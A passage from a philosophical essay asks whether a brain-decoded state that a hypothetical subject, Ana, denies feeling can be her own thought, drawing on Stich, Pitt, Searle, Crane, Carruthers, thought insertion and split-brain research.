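One of his examples is depth perception. In an experiment by Bela Julesz, a person's two eyes see the same random pattern of black and white dots, except that one patch is shifted slightly sideways in one eye's image. The person sees the patch in front of or behind the rest, but can't say why. Her visual system must register the small difference between the two images, but she has no belief about where dots fall on her retinas.

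In another study, men who saw two nearly identical photographs of a woman found her more attractive in the one where her pupils were larger. Most could not name any difference between the photographs. Something in the men had registered the size of the pupils and affected their opinion.

Stich gives two reasons for not calling these states beliefs. The first is that people lack access to them. People can normally tell you what they believe when you ask, unless something specific prevents it, such as the repression that psychoanalysts describe. The second is that the states are inferentially isolated, whereas a belief can combine with almost any other belief to produce a new one. If a man believes that the woman's pupils are larger in one photograph, and that her earlobes are too, he can conclude that several of her features have changed. If his visual system has merely registered the pupils,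 it may affect how attractive he finds her, but it will not help him reach that conclusion.

Gilbert Harman thought that states like these are beliefs because the brain uses them as premises in inference. Stich agrees that the brain may draw inferences from them but denies that only beliefs can serve as premises. He thinks the old distinction between beliefs and these states marks a real psychological difference between one large system in which information flows freely and many small ones in which it does not.

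A state can have one of the two marks of belief without the other. A later discussion, also called *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, describes a case in which you consciously judge that a certain rule of grammar holds and believe that, if it does, Chomsky is mistaken, but are not disposed to conclude that he is. It would be natural to say that you believe the rule holds and are being irrational. If so, inferential isolation alone does not stop a state from being a belief.

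The pattern decoded from Ana's brain could have been her stored belief becoming active or a subdoxastic state on a related subject. Her auditory system, for example, might have registered that the experimenter's voice resembles her brother's and made her slightly uneasy. Her "no" is evidence for a subdoxastic state but not proof, since something could have blocked her access to the belief. Relying on her answers to further questions would also be unwise. Stich suggests that asking the men in the photograph experiment about the pupils would make them form a new belief, not reveal one they already had. Asking Ana about her brother could do the same.

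### What would have to be known about Ana

To show that the pattern had the same content as the decoder's sentence, researchers would need to know how it differs from the patterns for similar thoughts. They could ask Ana to think that one person should call or visit another, choosing from herself, her brother and her sister. Six ordered pairs of people and two verbs make twelve thoughts. If a decoder trained on any eleven of them could identify the twelfth, it would have learned something like a grammar. The researchers would then have to show that the spontaneous pattern had the same structure and that other parts of Ana's brain responded to it.

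They would also need to test how the pattern affects her reasoning. Suppose Ana learns that her brother has lost his phone. If the pattern means that she should call him, it should tend to make her think of another way to reach him, or give up the idea. If it makes her equally restless whatever she learns about his phone, it is probably closer to a vague unease about family. The test could also show whether she judges that she should call or is remembering her mother's nagging, because the judgment will make her look for a way to call and the memory may not.

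Ana's past matters because the pattern might have become linked to her brother as she learned to recognize him, as she learned the word "brother", or only during the training sessions, when researchers kept showing her sentences about relatives. Her surroundings determine which man the thought is about and what her words mean. If she grew up speaking a language in which the word for "brother" also covers male cousins, an English-language decoder might output "brother" when she ought to call her cousin Luis.

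## Whether a state that is not felt can be a thought

Suppose the researchers find that an active pattern in Ana's brain had the content *I should call my brother* and affected her reasoning as such a thought should. Suppose also that she is right that she felt no such thing. Philosophers would still disagree about whether she was thinking that she should call him. More scanning may not help, because they disagree about what a thought is.

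### Thinking as an experience

On the phenomenal view of thought, thinking is an experience, and what the experience is like at least partly determines what the person is thinking. Lennon, in *Are Phenomenal Theories of Thought Chauvinistic?*, gives a precise version. For any content p, there is a felt property C such that:

- necessarily, anyone who thinks that p has C
- necessarily, anyone who has C thinks some related content p*

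The content p* can differ from p because a person's surroundings may also contribute to what she thinks. Ana and her duplicate on Twin Earth would have the same felt property when they thought "My ring is gold", though they would be thinking about different metals. But neither could have her thought without that property. So on this view, there can be no unfelt thoughts for a decoder to detect.

Property C is an example of cognitive phenomenology, a kind of feeling that defenders of the view distinguish from mental images, bodily sensations and words in one's head. Lennon's example is suddenly realizing that you have locked your keys in your apartment, without picturing the keys or saying anything to yourself. Galen Strawson, Terence Horgan and Angela Mendelovici defend versions of the view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality*, relatively few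 philosophers accept the strongest version, on which only felt states are about anything.

### How people know what they are thinking

Pitt (2004), in *The Phenomenology of Cognition*, bases an argument for cognitive phenomenology on self-knowledge:

1. People can normally tell which conscious thought they are having without observing themselves or drawing an inference.
2. They could not do this unless each kind of conscious thought had its own felt character, unlike that of any other mental state, which made it the thought it is.
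3. So each kind of conscious thought has such a felt character.

You can know that you are thinking about rain without noticing yourself reach for an umbrella. Pitt compares this to seeing. You can pick out an apple by sight only because it looks some way to you, and he thinks you can pick out a thought by attending to it only because there is something it is like to have it. A green apple can look brown in bad light, but a sensation that feels painful is painful. He concludes that the felt character of a thought doesn't just indicate which thought it is, but makes it that thought.

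The weak point is step 2. If introspection merely copies mental states into beliefs, as the mechanism in Bogardus's surgeon story does, people could know what they are thinking without inference or any special feeling. Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich defend a mechanism of this kind. Kemmerer's *Are we ever aware of concepts?* quotes their remark that, as best they can tell, believing that 17 is prime feels no different from believing that 19 is prime. Pitt would answer that people experience the thoughts themselves, and that this experience makes their beliefs about those thoughts justified and not merely true. This answer will mostly persuade people who already find cognitive phenomenology in their own experience.

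*Introspection, Phenomenality, and the Availability of Intentional Content* considers a different objection. Someone can tell that she is thinking "I know the shop is closed" without being able to tell by introspection what knowledge is. If the felt character of her thought constituted its content, she should be able to introspect all of that content. One of the paper's replies is that part of the concept of knowledge may remain unconscious. But a philosopher who accepts that part of a thought's content can be unconscious needs to explain why all of it could not be.

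Even if Pitt's argument succeeds, it applies only to conscious thoughts. *Conscious Occurrent Thought* defends cognitive phenomenology for conscious thoughts but allows that some thoughts are unconscious. Pitt also suspects, because of certain blindsight cases, that a state can have phenomenal character even when there is nothing it is like for the person to be in it. If so, Ana's state could have the phenomenal character of a thought about her brother without her feeling it.

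### Ruling out strange contents

The argument from determinacy, which Horgan and others have defended, applies more directly to unconscious states. When Ana consciously thinks of her brother, she is definitely thinking of a man. The philosopher W. V. Quine pointed out that a word we would translate as "rabbit" might mean "undetached rabbit part", since wherever there is a rabbit there are also undetached parts of one. Likewise, whenever Ana sees or calls her brother, undetached parts of him are there too. If we reinterpret her other thoughts to match, everything she does is consistent with her thinking of either the man or his undetached parts. According to the argument, only the felt character of her thought rules out the parts, so a state that lacks felt character has no definite content of its own.

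Other facts might rule it out, though. Lewis later suggested that some things are more natural objects of thought than others, and a whole man is a more natural one than an attached part of a man. It is also unclear how a feeling would rule it out. Ana may struggle to say how thinking of her brother feels different from thinking of his undetached parts, apart from the words. Defenders of the argument reply that she still knows at once that she means the man, and that a ranking she has never heard of cannot explain how she knows.

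Some of them also hold that an unconscious state can get definite content from the conscious thoughts it tends to produce. On this view, the pattern in Ana's brain could be about her brother, although they would not call it a thought.

### Thoughts the phenomenal view might leave out

Lennon defends the phenomenal view against the charge that it is chauvinistic, meaning that it denies mental states to creatures that have them. The philosopher Robert Wilson reported thinking that George Bush was president while imagining one of Bush's speeches on CNN, then thinking it again later and noticing nothing. Lennon replies that failing to notice a feeling is different from noticing that it is absent. You may not notice how your feet feel in your shoes until you attend to them, and Wilson was looking for sights and sounds.

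This reply weakens Ana's denial. If a philosopher who is deliberately examining a thought can miss its felt character, Ana could easily miss it in a noisy scanner. Someone who holds the phenomenal view can therefore accept the decoder's result, but only if they conclude that she felt the thought and was wrong about her experience as well as about what she was thinking.

In *Cognitive access and cognitive phenomenology*, Sebastián (2016) argues that if feeling does not depend on access, defenders of cognitive phenomenology should expect some felt thoughts that people cannot report. As part of his evidence that feeling and access are separate, he points out that people have experiences in dreams even though the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a frontal brain region he considers essential for access, is much less active during sleep. But people can often describe a dream when they wake up, so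 they may have had some access to it while dreaming.

Wilson also doubted that two people who think the same thing must share any feeling. Lennon grants that one person may hear the words "Bush is president" while the other pictures the White House. But he thinks they still share a feeling, much as a person seeing crimson and a person seeing scarlet both see red.

Functionalists object, more basically, that a creature could think without feeling anything. A philosophical zombie functions exactly as a person does but has no experiences. When it rains, the zombie says so and takes an umbrella, so functionalists would say it thinks that it is raining. Lennon replies that a zombie that winces is not in pain, and that in the same way a zombie that acts as if it thinks is not thinking. He also imagines a creature whose feelings are swapped, so that inwardly it seems to the creature that it is not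 raining while it reaches for an umbrella. He considers this irrational and argues that functionalists cannot explain why, since on their view the creature thinks that it is raining.

Functionalists can reply that unless the way a feeling feels determines its content, which they deny, the feeling is not a feeling *that it is not raining*. The comparison with pain doesn't help either unless thoughts, like pains, have to be felt, which is the point in dispute.

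### Experiments on unconscious thought

In the 2000s the psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues reported that people make better complex decisions if something distracts them first. Lennon describes an experiment in which participants read about several potential roommates. One group then thought carefully about the candidates for a few minutes while another solved anagrams, and then both groups chose a roommate. The anagram group tended to choose better. Dijksterhuis and colleagues concluded that this group had kept thinking about the roommates unconsciously.

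In 2015 Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues tested 399 people under conditions that were supposed to be ideal for producing the effect, and found no advantage for distraction. Their analysis of earlier studies found the advantage only in small ones, which are more likely to produce large effects by chance. Even a real advantage would have another possible explanation. Participants may have formed a good impression while reading, which further deliberation made worse and distraction left unchanged.

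Lennon's own reply does not depend on the failed replication. He says that thoughts are states, that thinking is a process that operates on them, and that this process can be unconscious. A critic will object that an unconscious process needs unconscious states to work on. Lennon accepts that there may be unconscious states with contents such as "roommate B is best", but denies that they are thoughts.

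Lennon compares unconscious states to beliefs. A father believes that it is Wednesday and that he has to pick up his son early on Wednesdays. He may unconsciously infer that he has to pick up his son early today, but consciously think this only when a student asks to meet that afternoon. According to Lennon, the unconscious state gets its content from the conscious judgment it disposes the father to make.

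He and his opponents could then agree that Ana's brain contained an active state with the content *I should call my brother*, that she did not feel it, and that it affected what she did. They would still disagree about where the content came from, but much of the remaining dispute would be about what the word "thought" means.

### States that could become conscious

John Searle accepted unconscious mental states, but his connection principle holds that an unconscious brain state can be mental only if it could in principle become conscious. A sleeping person's belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris qualifies. The principle excludes the brain processes that regulate her heartbeat, and it would also exclude rules of grammar that she could never become aware of following.

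González-Castán (1999) sets out Searle's argument in *The Connection Principle and the Classificatory Scheme of Reality*. A thought presents its object in a particular way, which Searle calls its aspectual shape. Ana can think of a man as her brother without thinking of him as the tallest man in his office, even if he is both. Kurthen and Linke (2010) explain in *The ontology of aspectual shape* that, for Searle, no neurophysiological description can account for aspectual shape. Yet he also holds that a state consists only of neurophysiology while it is unconscious. He concludes that an unconscious state is mental only because it can cause a conscious thought.

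González-Castán objects that a seed can cause a tree without being an unconscious tree. Schröder (2010), in *Token-identity, consciousness, and the connection principle*, argues that the mere potential to become conscious does not preserve a state's aspectual shape, as actually being conscious does. Searle answers that when we talk about unconscious mental states, we are talking about what the brain has the power to cause. This makes his position consistent, but leaves little that is mental about a state while it is unconscious.

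It is also hard to say what "could" means in Searle's connection principle. In *What Is The Connection Principle?*, Fodor and Lepore imagine a pill that makes all the mental processes involved in language available to introspection. If the possibility of such a pill is enough to satisfy the principle, then the principle excludes hardly anything that cognitive scientists propose. Fodor and Lepore think Searle needs the stronger claim that the very same state could have been conscious.

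Tip-of-the-tongue experiences give a reason to doubt that an unfelt state can become conscious and still be the same state. When a word is on the tip of your tongue, you can often guess its first letter and number of syllables correctly. On one explanation, the brain's representation of the word is active but below the threshold for consciousness. Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and the representation is at 0.5. At 0.8 you would have the word, but the representation would affect your speech and reasoning so differently that it might not be the same state made conscious. A scanner could measure both levels, but that would not show whether they are levels of the same state.

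Brain evidence could still show whether the pattern in Ana's brain has the power Searle describes. Researchers could strengthen the pattern by stimulating her brain and see whether she began to think of calling her brother. They could also look for obstacles. If the pattern led to a conscious thought on 70 of 100 quiet occasions but only 5 of 100 noisy ones, the scanner's noise would be a plausible obstacle. But her stored belief that she should call also has the power to produce that thought, even when she is asleep. So a state can have this power without being something she is thinking now.

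### Unconscious states without an exact content

Crane (2017), in *The Unity of Unconsciousness*, accepts unconscious representation but thinks it is often less specific than the sentences we use to describe it. In his terminology, beliefs are always unconscious and thoughts are always conscious. A person's beliefs, in his view, form a single worldview rather than a collection of separate sentences, so it would be absurd to say that someone has exactly 1,758,876 of them. When we ascribe a belief to someone, we use a sentence as a simplified model of part of that worldview, just as Rutherford used the solar system to model the atom.

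Crane imagines three people looking at the Houses of Parliament. Alice is an expert on the British constitution, Bert uses "British" to mean "English", and Carol does not distinguish parliament from government. All three believe this is the British Parliament, but they would draw very different conclusions from that belief. Putting a belief into words can make it more definite than it was.

Before the experimenter spoke to Ana, she may have been inclined to feel guilty about her brother, to glance at her phone and to avoid talking about him with her mother. "I should call my brother", "I have neglected him" and "He will be hurt" might all describe these inclinations equally well. If so, the question of exactly what she was unconsciously thinking would have no answer, and the decoder's sentence would be one of several acceptable descriptions.

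Majeed, in *The Relationship Between Conscious and Unconscious Intentionality*, doubts that conscious thoughts are any more definite than unconscious ones. He argues that Crane relies on words to make conscious thoughts definite, and that Crane therefore has to assume people mostly think in words. But the sudden thought about the locked keys had no words. If Majeed is right, some of the thoughts Ana does feel may also have no exact content. Crane could instead say, like Pitt, that felt character makes conscious thoughts definite, but he would have to answer the objections to the phenomenal view.

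### Thoughts that do not need to be felt

For functionalists, a state is a thought because of what it does, so a thought can exist without being felt. But a state that Ana could not report would lack part of a thought's usual role, so the decoder could still be wrong about her. Functionalists have to decide how much of that role a state can lose and still be a thought, and there may be no sharp limit.

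According to *Higher-order Thought Theory Meets Phenomenal Intentionality Theory* (2022), higher-order theories explain consciousness as higher-order representation, which means representing one's own mental states. On such a theory, Ana's thought about her brother is conscious if she also represents herself as having it. If she doesn't, she still has the same thought, but unconsciously. Testing this would take two decoders, one for the thought and one for her awareness of it.

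These theories have trouble with cases in which a person misrepresents her own thought. If Ana were thinking about her brother but represented herself as thinking about her mother, it is unclear what her experience would be like. David Rosenthal, who developed a leading version of the theory, answers that her experience would match the higher-order representation, so she would seem to herself to be thinking about her mother. But then a person could seem to herself to be having a thought she is not having.

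Kemmerer goes further and holds that concepts never enter experience. You can see or imagine a particular chair from a particular angle, but it is hard to say what it would be like to experience chairs in general. He concludes that people experience sensations, movements, emotions and images (including inner speech), but not the concepts that give these meaning. His argument shows that experiencing a concept would not be like seeing a picture, but defenders of cognitive phenomenology already accept that.

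The Brains Blog's *Thought and Cognitive Phenomenology* (2017) argues that anyone who rejects cognitive phenomenology must deny that conscious thought exists, which it treats as absurd. But the linguist Ray Jackendoff, whom Kemmerer quotes, suggests that "there really are no such things as conscious thoughts". If he is right, Ana's unfelt thought is unusual only because no words or images came with it.

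Peter Carruthers holds that judgments and decisions are never conscious. If you say to yourself, "I'll call him tonight," the words are conscious, but Carruthers denies that they are the decision, because they lead you to call only with the help of further unconscious states, such as a wish to do what you said you would. He thinks people learn about their own judgments and decisions much as they learn about other people's, by interpreting evidence. They have more evidence in their own case, including inner speech and images, and they interpret it so quickly that their knowledge seems direct.

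Carruthers draws on cases in which people sincerely give false explanations of what they do. In one case, surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of a man's brain to treat severe epilepsy. When researchers showed the word "walk" only to the right half, he got up. They asked him why, and he said he was going to get a Coke. The left half, which controlled his speech, had not received the word and apparently made up a reason.

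One could object that the patient was wrong only about why he acted, and that people may still know directly what they are thinking. Carruthers replies that people who make up explanations cannot tell that they are doing so, so their impression of knowing directly is weak evidence that they do. Pitt argues that people cannot know all their thoughts by inference, because that would lead to an infinite regress. The regress seems to arise only if people must know their premises before using them. Stich's example of depth perception suggests that they need not, since the visual system uses information about the two eyes' images that the person does not know she has.

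If Carruthers is right, Ana's "no" was an interpretation. She remembered the noise of the scanner and no words or images about her brother, so she concluded that she had not been thinking of him. She would have concluded the same if she had unconsciously judged that she should call him, so her denial is weak evidence that she made no such judgment. Her "yes" on other occasions would be an interpretation too, so a decoder trained on her reports would be trained partly on her guesses about herself.

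### Ana's unfelt state

If the decoder correctly detected an active state with the content *I should call my brother*, and Ana felt nothing, the positions give these answers:

| Position | Was she thinking that she should call? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Phenomenal view of all thought | No | A thought must be felt, though an unfelt state may share its content |
| Phenomenal view of conscious thought only | Possibly | Felt character is necessary for conscious thoughts, but there may be others |
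| Searle | No | The state may count as mental because it could cause a conscious thought, but it had not done so |
| Crane | No | Thoughts are conscious, and the sentence only models part of her worldview |
| Functionalism | Yes, if the state did enough of what such a thought does | Feeling is not part of what makes a state a thought |
| Higher-order theories | Yes, if the state was a thought | She lacked only a representation of herself as having it |
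| Carruthers | Yes, if the state was a judgment | Judgments are never conscious |

If Ana did feel the thought but overlooked it, Searle, Crane and defenders of the phenomenal view could all agree that she was thinking it. On a higher-order theory, she could have felt it only if she represented herself as having it. According to Carruthers, she could have felt only the words or images that came with the thought.

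## What makes an unfelt thought the person's own

Suppose the functionalists are right, and the unfelt state in Ana's brain was an occurrent thought that she should call her brother. The thought occurred in her brain, but Ana may not have been the one thinking it. Her brain does many things that she does not do, such as regulating her heartbeat, and producing this thought may be another of them.

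### What a person does and what her brain does

Finding edges is the standard example of something a brain does and a person doesn't. Suppose Ana looks at the rim of the scanner, and a row of cells in her visual system registers light levels of 10, 10, 10, 50, 50 and 50. Subtracting each number from the next gives 0, 0, 40, 0 and 0, and the 40 marks the edge. Vision scientists such as David Marr have proposed that early vision performs much more complicated calculations of this general kind. Ana sees the rim, but she doesn't subtract anything, and she could not report the 40 or draw a conclusion from it.

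In 1969 Dennett distinguished personal explanations of behavior, which mention people and their sensations, thoughts and activities, from subpersonal ones, which mention the brain and its parts. Drayson explains in *The personal/subpersonal distinction* that psychologists at the time were dividing abilities such as depth perception into simpler ones and assigning each to a subsystem that "discriminates" or "evaluates". Critics objected that only whole people do such things, and that describing a part of the brain this way is like calling a hydrogen atom wet because water is. They also objected that explaining a person's intelligence by intelligent parts leads to an infinite regress. Dennett replied that the parts behave enough like people for the words to fit. He said there is no regress because each subsystem consists of simpler ones, until the simplest need no mental description.

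If Dennett is right, part of Ana's brain could, in a modest sense, judge that she should call her brother without Ana judging it. But Drayson stresses that Dennett was distinguishing two kinds of explanation, and that the same state might appear in both. So Ana's pattern may still be her own thought, even though neuroscientists can describe it as part of a mechanism. Many philosophers now use "subpersonal state" more narrowly, for what Stich called subdoxastic states.

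*Personal/subpersonal distinction revisited* separates personal from subpersonal statements by what they are "transparently about". "Ana thinks that she should call her brother" is about Ana, but "this pattern has the content *I should call my brother*" is about a pattern of brain activity. A decoder's output directly supports at most the second statement. Hornsby (2000), in *Personal and sub-personal*, argues that we can see mental causation only at the personal level. If she is right, tracing a chain of events from the pattern to Ana's hand would not be enough to show that Ana reached for her phone because she thought she should call.

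### Four criteria of ownership

Philosophers have suggested several things that could make a thought someone's own:

- Location: the thought occurs in her brain.
- Role: it is available to her for reasoning and for deciding what to do.
- Awareness: it appears in her stream of consciousness.
- Authorship or endorsement: she produced it, or she stands behind it.

If a thought belongs to whoever's brain it occurs in, then this thought is Ana's, but so is her brain's calculation that finds the rim of the scanner. Once we know that one of two people is having a thought, we can use its location to work out which one, but not whether the thought belongs to a person or only to a part of one.

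Role excludes the edge calculation because Ana cannot use its intermediate results for anything else. The thought about calling her brother is a less clear case. She could not use it to answer the experimenter, but he had asked whether a thought had gone through her mind, not about her brother. If he had asked what she needed to do that evening, the thought might have made her say "Call my brother" sooner than she otherwise would. In that case she could use its content without knowing she was having the thought. The fewer such uses the thought has, the weaker the reason to call it hers.

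One criterion is that a thought is a person's own only if she is aware of it. An unfelt thought would then not be hers, because we are supposing that she neither felt it nor had access to it. Someone who accepts this criterion has to say either that an unfelt thought has no thinker or that there are no unfelt thoughts.

Authorship of a thought is different from endorsement. Ana may have produced the thought in the sense that it arose from her own beliefs and wishes, even if she never set out to think it. To endorse it, she would have to agree with it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an addict who wants a drug but does not want to want it. Pickard writes in *Schizophrenia and the Epistemology of Self-Knowledge* that Frankfurt thought such a man could meaningfully say that "the force moving him is other than his own".

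Richard Moran, whom Pickard also discusses, describes two ways of finding out what you believe. You can treat the belief as something already there to discover, usually by introspection, or you can make up your mind. If someone asks Ana whether she believes she should call her brother, she can remember that she owes him a call and conclude that she should. She would then know what she believes because she had just decided it.

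Ana would therefore endorse the content of the decoder's sentence. But people would endorse many things they are not thinking at the moment, so this does not show that she was thinking it in the scanner. A thought can also be a person's own even if they do not endorse it. A loving father who suddenly imagines hurting his child may be horrified, but the thought is still his.

### Thoughts that people disown

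Some people with schizophrenia say they have thoughts that are not their own, a symptom called thought insertion. One patient said that thoughts such as "Kill God" came from a man called Chris, and added, "It's just like my mind working, but it isn't." The legal scholar Elyn Saks recalled that ideas came into her head while she was walking, and that she knew at once they belonged to the houses she was passing. *Does consciousness entail subjectivity?* (Billon, 2011) reports that about a fifth of people with schizophrenia experience thought insertion at some time.

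These patients agree that the thoughts are in their minds, but they don't accept that this makes the thoughts theirs. Yet Langland-Hassan (2008) observes in *Fractured Phenomenologies* that most people find it hard to see how a thought in your mind could fail to be yours, although a laptop in your house could easily belong to someone else.

One response is to distinguish ownership from authorship. *Authorship and Control over Thoughts* (2014) argues that a thought you introspect is yours by definition, even if you don't regard yourself as its author. In an influential account along these lines, Lynn Stephens and George Graham propose that people keep track of whether their thoughts fit what they take themselves to believe and want. Suppose a woman who considers herself a caring mother finds the words "Bad mother" running through her mind. She can't explain them by anything she believes, so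 she doesn't feel that she produced them. Since the words seem to express an intelligent point of view, she concludes that someone else did.

Langland-Hassan objects that disowned thoughts and voices often fit a person's aims well. One woman heard her dead father and grandmother give her helpful advice about buying a car. Also, few people believe in thought insertion before they become ill, so the belief that Chris is inserting thoughts should fit badly with their other beliefs. On this account, that belief should also seem to come from someone else, but patients regard it as their own.

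Billon adds a comparison with obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which people have repeated, unwanted thoughts that conflict with how they see themselves and that they cannot suppress. They still say that the thoughts are theirs, and often worry about what this reveals about them. This is a strong objection to the idea that people disown thoughts because the thoughts fit badly or seem beyond their control. A patient quoted in *I Me Mine* said that her own thoughts "might say the same thing" as the alien ones, but that the feeling was different, which makes a mismatch in content look even less important.

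The philosopher John Campbell proposed a causal account, building on a theory by the psychologist Chris Frith. It treats thinking somewhat like moving an arm:

1. A person's standing beliefs and desires lead her brain to issue an instruction to produce a thought.
2. The brain sends a copy of the instruction to a monitoring system.
3. The thought occurs, and the monitor compares it with the copy.
4. If they match, she has a sense of having produced the thought. If the copy never arrived, the thought seems to come from nowhere.

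Campbell adds that a person's thoughts are hers partly because they are products of her "long-standing beliefs and desires" and can change those beliefs and desires. Pickard points out that this second idea does not depend on the monitor, and she thinks it is the more promising one. The monitor does not explain why a patient disowns "Kill God" but not "Grass is green". It also does not account for the feelings and impulses that patients disown, such as one man's urge to empty his urine bottle over a dinner trolley, which he attributed to the X-ray department.

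Pickard suggests that patients disown thoughts they do not endorse. Normally, if you judge that there is no reason to be angry with someone, your anger fades, and so do your angry thoughts. In thought insertion, the thoughts continue despite the patient's judgment. For example, a patient who has decided that he does not want God dead believes that he has no such wish, but through introspection he keeps finding what looks like an expression of it. Disowning the thought resolves the conflict. This account explains why other people can partly understand the experience, since addicts and people with shameful thoughts feel something similar. But people with obsessive thoughts have the same conflict and do not disown their thoughts, so a lack of endorsement cannot be the whole explanation.

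In *Mental agency and rational subjectivity*, Campbell (2023; a different Campbell) asks anyone who explains ownership of a thought by agency to say what kind of agency they mean. It can't be effort, since a song can run through your head without effort and still seem to be in your own mind.

### Whether inserted thoughts are felt, or are thoughts at all

Billon believes the patients who say that a thought is in them but not theirs. He thinks "in me" means only that they can always notice the thought easily. A picture on a screen inside your skull would be in you in this sense, without being your thought. He proposes that patients notice inserted thoughts without feeling them, so that observing the thought feels like something but thinking it does not. This would fit the patient who said that the thought felt like "a piece of information". It would also make thought insertion more like Ana's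 case, because the thought would be unfelt in both, although the patient would know about the thought and Ana would not.

*Agency and Anxiety* replies that the patient still lacks a sense of agency on this account, because he finds a thought that does not seem to have come from his own thinking. The two explanations may therefore be compatible, since the lack of feeling could explain the missing sense of agency.

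Patel, in *Thought Insertion without Thought*, questions whether there is an inserted thought. If you dream that you are running a mile, you are not running. Similarly, Patel argues, a patient may simulate the whole event of having someone else's thought put into his mind, without having the thought. Most researchers accept that nobody inserted anything but assume the patient did have the thought.

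Brain scans have not settled what makes an unfelt thought the person's own. Walsh and colleagues (2015) told highly suggestible people that an engineer would insert the rest of a sentence beginning "The dog" into their minds, and found reduced activity in language areas. Patel points out that participants could do this by simulating the thought, so the result does not show that they had it. Patel could accept the objection that a person can hardly simulate having the thought "Kill God" without representing killing God in some way, because representing something is not the same as judging it or wanting it. A decoder would also have difficulty distinguishing a thought from a simulated thought if both produced similar activity.

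### The reverse of Ana's case

On the usual view, a patient with thought insertion feels a thought and does not accept it as his own. Ana's would be a thought of her own that she does not feel. The four criteria apply to them differently:

| Criterion | Inserted thought | Ana's unfelt thought | Finding an edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Met | Met | Met |
| Role | Partly met: he can report it, but may not reason from it | Met if it affects her reasoning and plans | Not met |
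| Awareness | Met, though Billon denies that he feels it | Not met | Not met |
| Authorship | Disputed | Met if it came from her own beliefs and wishes | Not met |
| Endorsement | Usually not met | Met for the content, if anyone asks her | Does not apply |

Most researchers who study thought insertion try to explain why a thought *seems* to belong to someone else. Their explanations can't show whose thought Ana's was, because it did not seem to her to belong to anyone. What makes a thought someone's is a separate question, and one answer might cover both inserted and unfelt thoughts. The best candidate is John Campbell's idea that a person's thoughts depend on her standing beliefs and desires, and can change them. If Ana's thought arose from her belief that she owes her brother a call, and could lead her to plan one, it was hers whether or not she felt it. The edge calculation would not count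 as hers, because almost none of Ana's beliefs affect where her visual system finds an edge.

This answer also implies that many patients are wrong about whose thoughts they have. "Kill God" presumably came from something in the patient's own mind, since Chris did not put it there. If so, it was the patient's thought even though he disowned it, just as Ana's was hers even though she denied it. This conclusion is reasonable, but it rejects the patient's judgment about whose thought it was, although he has noticed something about the thought that no causal account has yet explained. The answer also counts stray thoughts as a person's own only if they depend on her beliefs and desires in some loose way, and nobody has said how loose the connection can be.

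### When one brain may have two owners

The man who got up at the word "walk" and said he was going to get a Coke was a split-brain patient, meaning surgeons had cut his corpus callosum, which connects the two halves of the brain. In such patients, the right half receives what appears on the left of the visual field and controls the left hand, but usually cannot speak. When researchers showed the word "Texas" on the left to a patient known as Joe, he drew a cowboy hat with his left hand but could not say why. This could mean that the right half of his brain had a thought that belonged to a second, silent subject.

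de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020), in *Split-Brain*, review evidence against this simple picture. Patients can say whether and where something appeared anywhere in the visual field, and can indicate it with either hand. So when earlier patients said they saw "nothing" on the left, they may have meant that they could not identify or name it. In one patient, success depended on where a picture appeared and what the task was, but not on whether he answered aloud or with a particular hand. This could mean that two subjects are coordinating their responses, or that one subject has experiences that do not fit together, like someone watching a film with the sound out of step. de Haan and colleagues conclude that the evidence is insufficient to decide.

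A later study of another patient, *Visual integration across fixation*, found that he was very poor at matching two items shown on opposite sides, though he felt confident in his answers. He could combine information from both sides when the task required him to work slowly and deliberately. This suggests that a person can reason with information that isn't automatically available to them, so the two halves of a brain may share only some thoughts.

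Very little connecting tissue may be enough to prevent the split. Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, tested three people whose corpus callosum had been completely cut and one man who still had about a centimeter of it at the back. In one test, an experimenter held up fingers on the patient's left, and the patient had to say how many. Other tests involved touch, language and copying patterns with blocks. The three people showed the usual signs of disconnection but the man showed none, although the researchers had expected his remaining fibers to help only with vision. He was the only patient tested with a partial cut, and more than five years had passed since his operation, so his brain may have reorganized.

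In split-brain patients, we can know which hemisphere contains a thought without knowing whether there is one subject who could be having it or two. Ana's corpus callosum is intact, and nothing in her behavior suggests a second subject. Her denial alone is not a good reason to suppose there is one.

### When two people may share a state

The neural bridge between the Hogan twins raises the opposite problem. Suppose an experimenter tickles one twin's foot and the other reports feeling it. There are at least three ways to describe what has happened:

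- The second twin introspects a sensation that belongs to her sister.
- The signal crosses the bridge and gives the second twin a similar sensation of her own.
- There is a single sensation, and both twins have it.

A sensation in the first twin's brain belongs to her alone if ownership depends on where the sensation occurs, but to both twins if it depends on who is aware of it. Someone who holds that whatever you introspect is yours by definition can't accept that the sensation is hers alone, though that idea seems intelligible. Billon similarly finds it easy to imagine that surgeons have connected him to another person, so that a thought he notices in himself is really that person's.

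Recording from both brains might not show whether the second twin has a sensation of her own or is aware of her sister's, since either would involve activity in her brain. The evidence from the twins also concerns sensations rather than thoughts. To show that one twin can introspect the other's thoughts, researchers would have to rule out that she was guessing from long familiarity or noticing small movements.

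### Thoughts felt by someone other than the speaker

Alternatively, Ana's denial may be true of the part of her that speaks, while another part felt the thought. Kastrup (2017) argues in *There Is an ‘Unconscious,’ but It May Well Be Conscious* that experiences can be dissociated, or cut off, from the self that introspects and reports. His clearest examples come from dissociative identity disorder, in which one person has several distinct personalities, or alters. In an old case, a patient called Miss Beauchamp had an alter, Sally, who claimed to know Miss Beauchamp's thoughts as they occurred, rather than by remembering them later.

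In a 2015 case, some of a German woman's alters claimed to be blind. While a blind alter was in control, EEG did not detect the brain activity that normally accompanies sight, although her eyes were open. This is good evidence that the alters differed in more than what they said. It doesn't show that two of them had experiences at the same time, as Sally claimed. Sally's claim is also weak evidence, because she might have formed her knowledge afterwards and believed she had had it all along.

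Kastrup goes much further and suggests that all mental processes may be felt somewhere. If so, all of Ana's thoughts are felt, though not always by the part of her that speaks. But someone's inability to report a state is not evidence that another part of her feels it. Researchers would need other signs, such as actions that served purposes Ana didn't know about.

If there were such signs, the question "Was it Ana's thought?" would have two answers. The thought would belong to Ana the human being, but the Ana who answered the experimenter could truthfully say it was not hers. Kastrup also mentions a man who, after an accident, could report what he remembered but could not experience the memories as his own. As in thought insertion, he had access without a sense of ownership, but the example involves no second person or alter who might have owned the memories.

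### What brain evidence can establish about ownership

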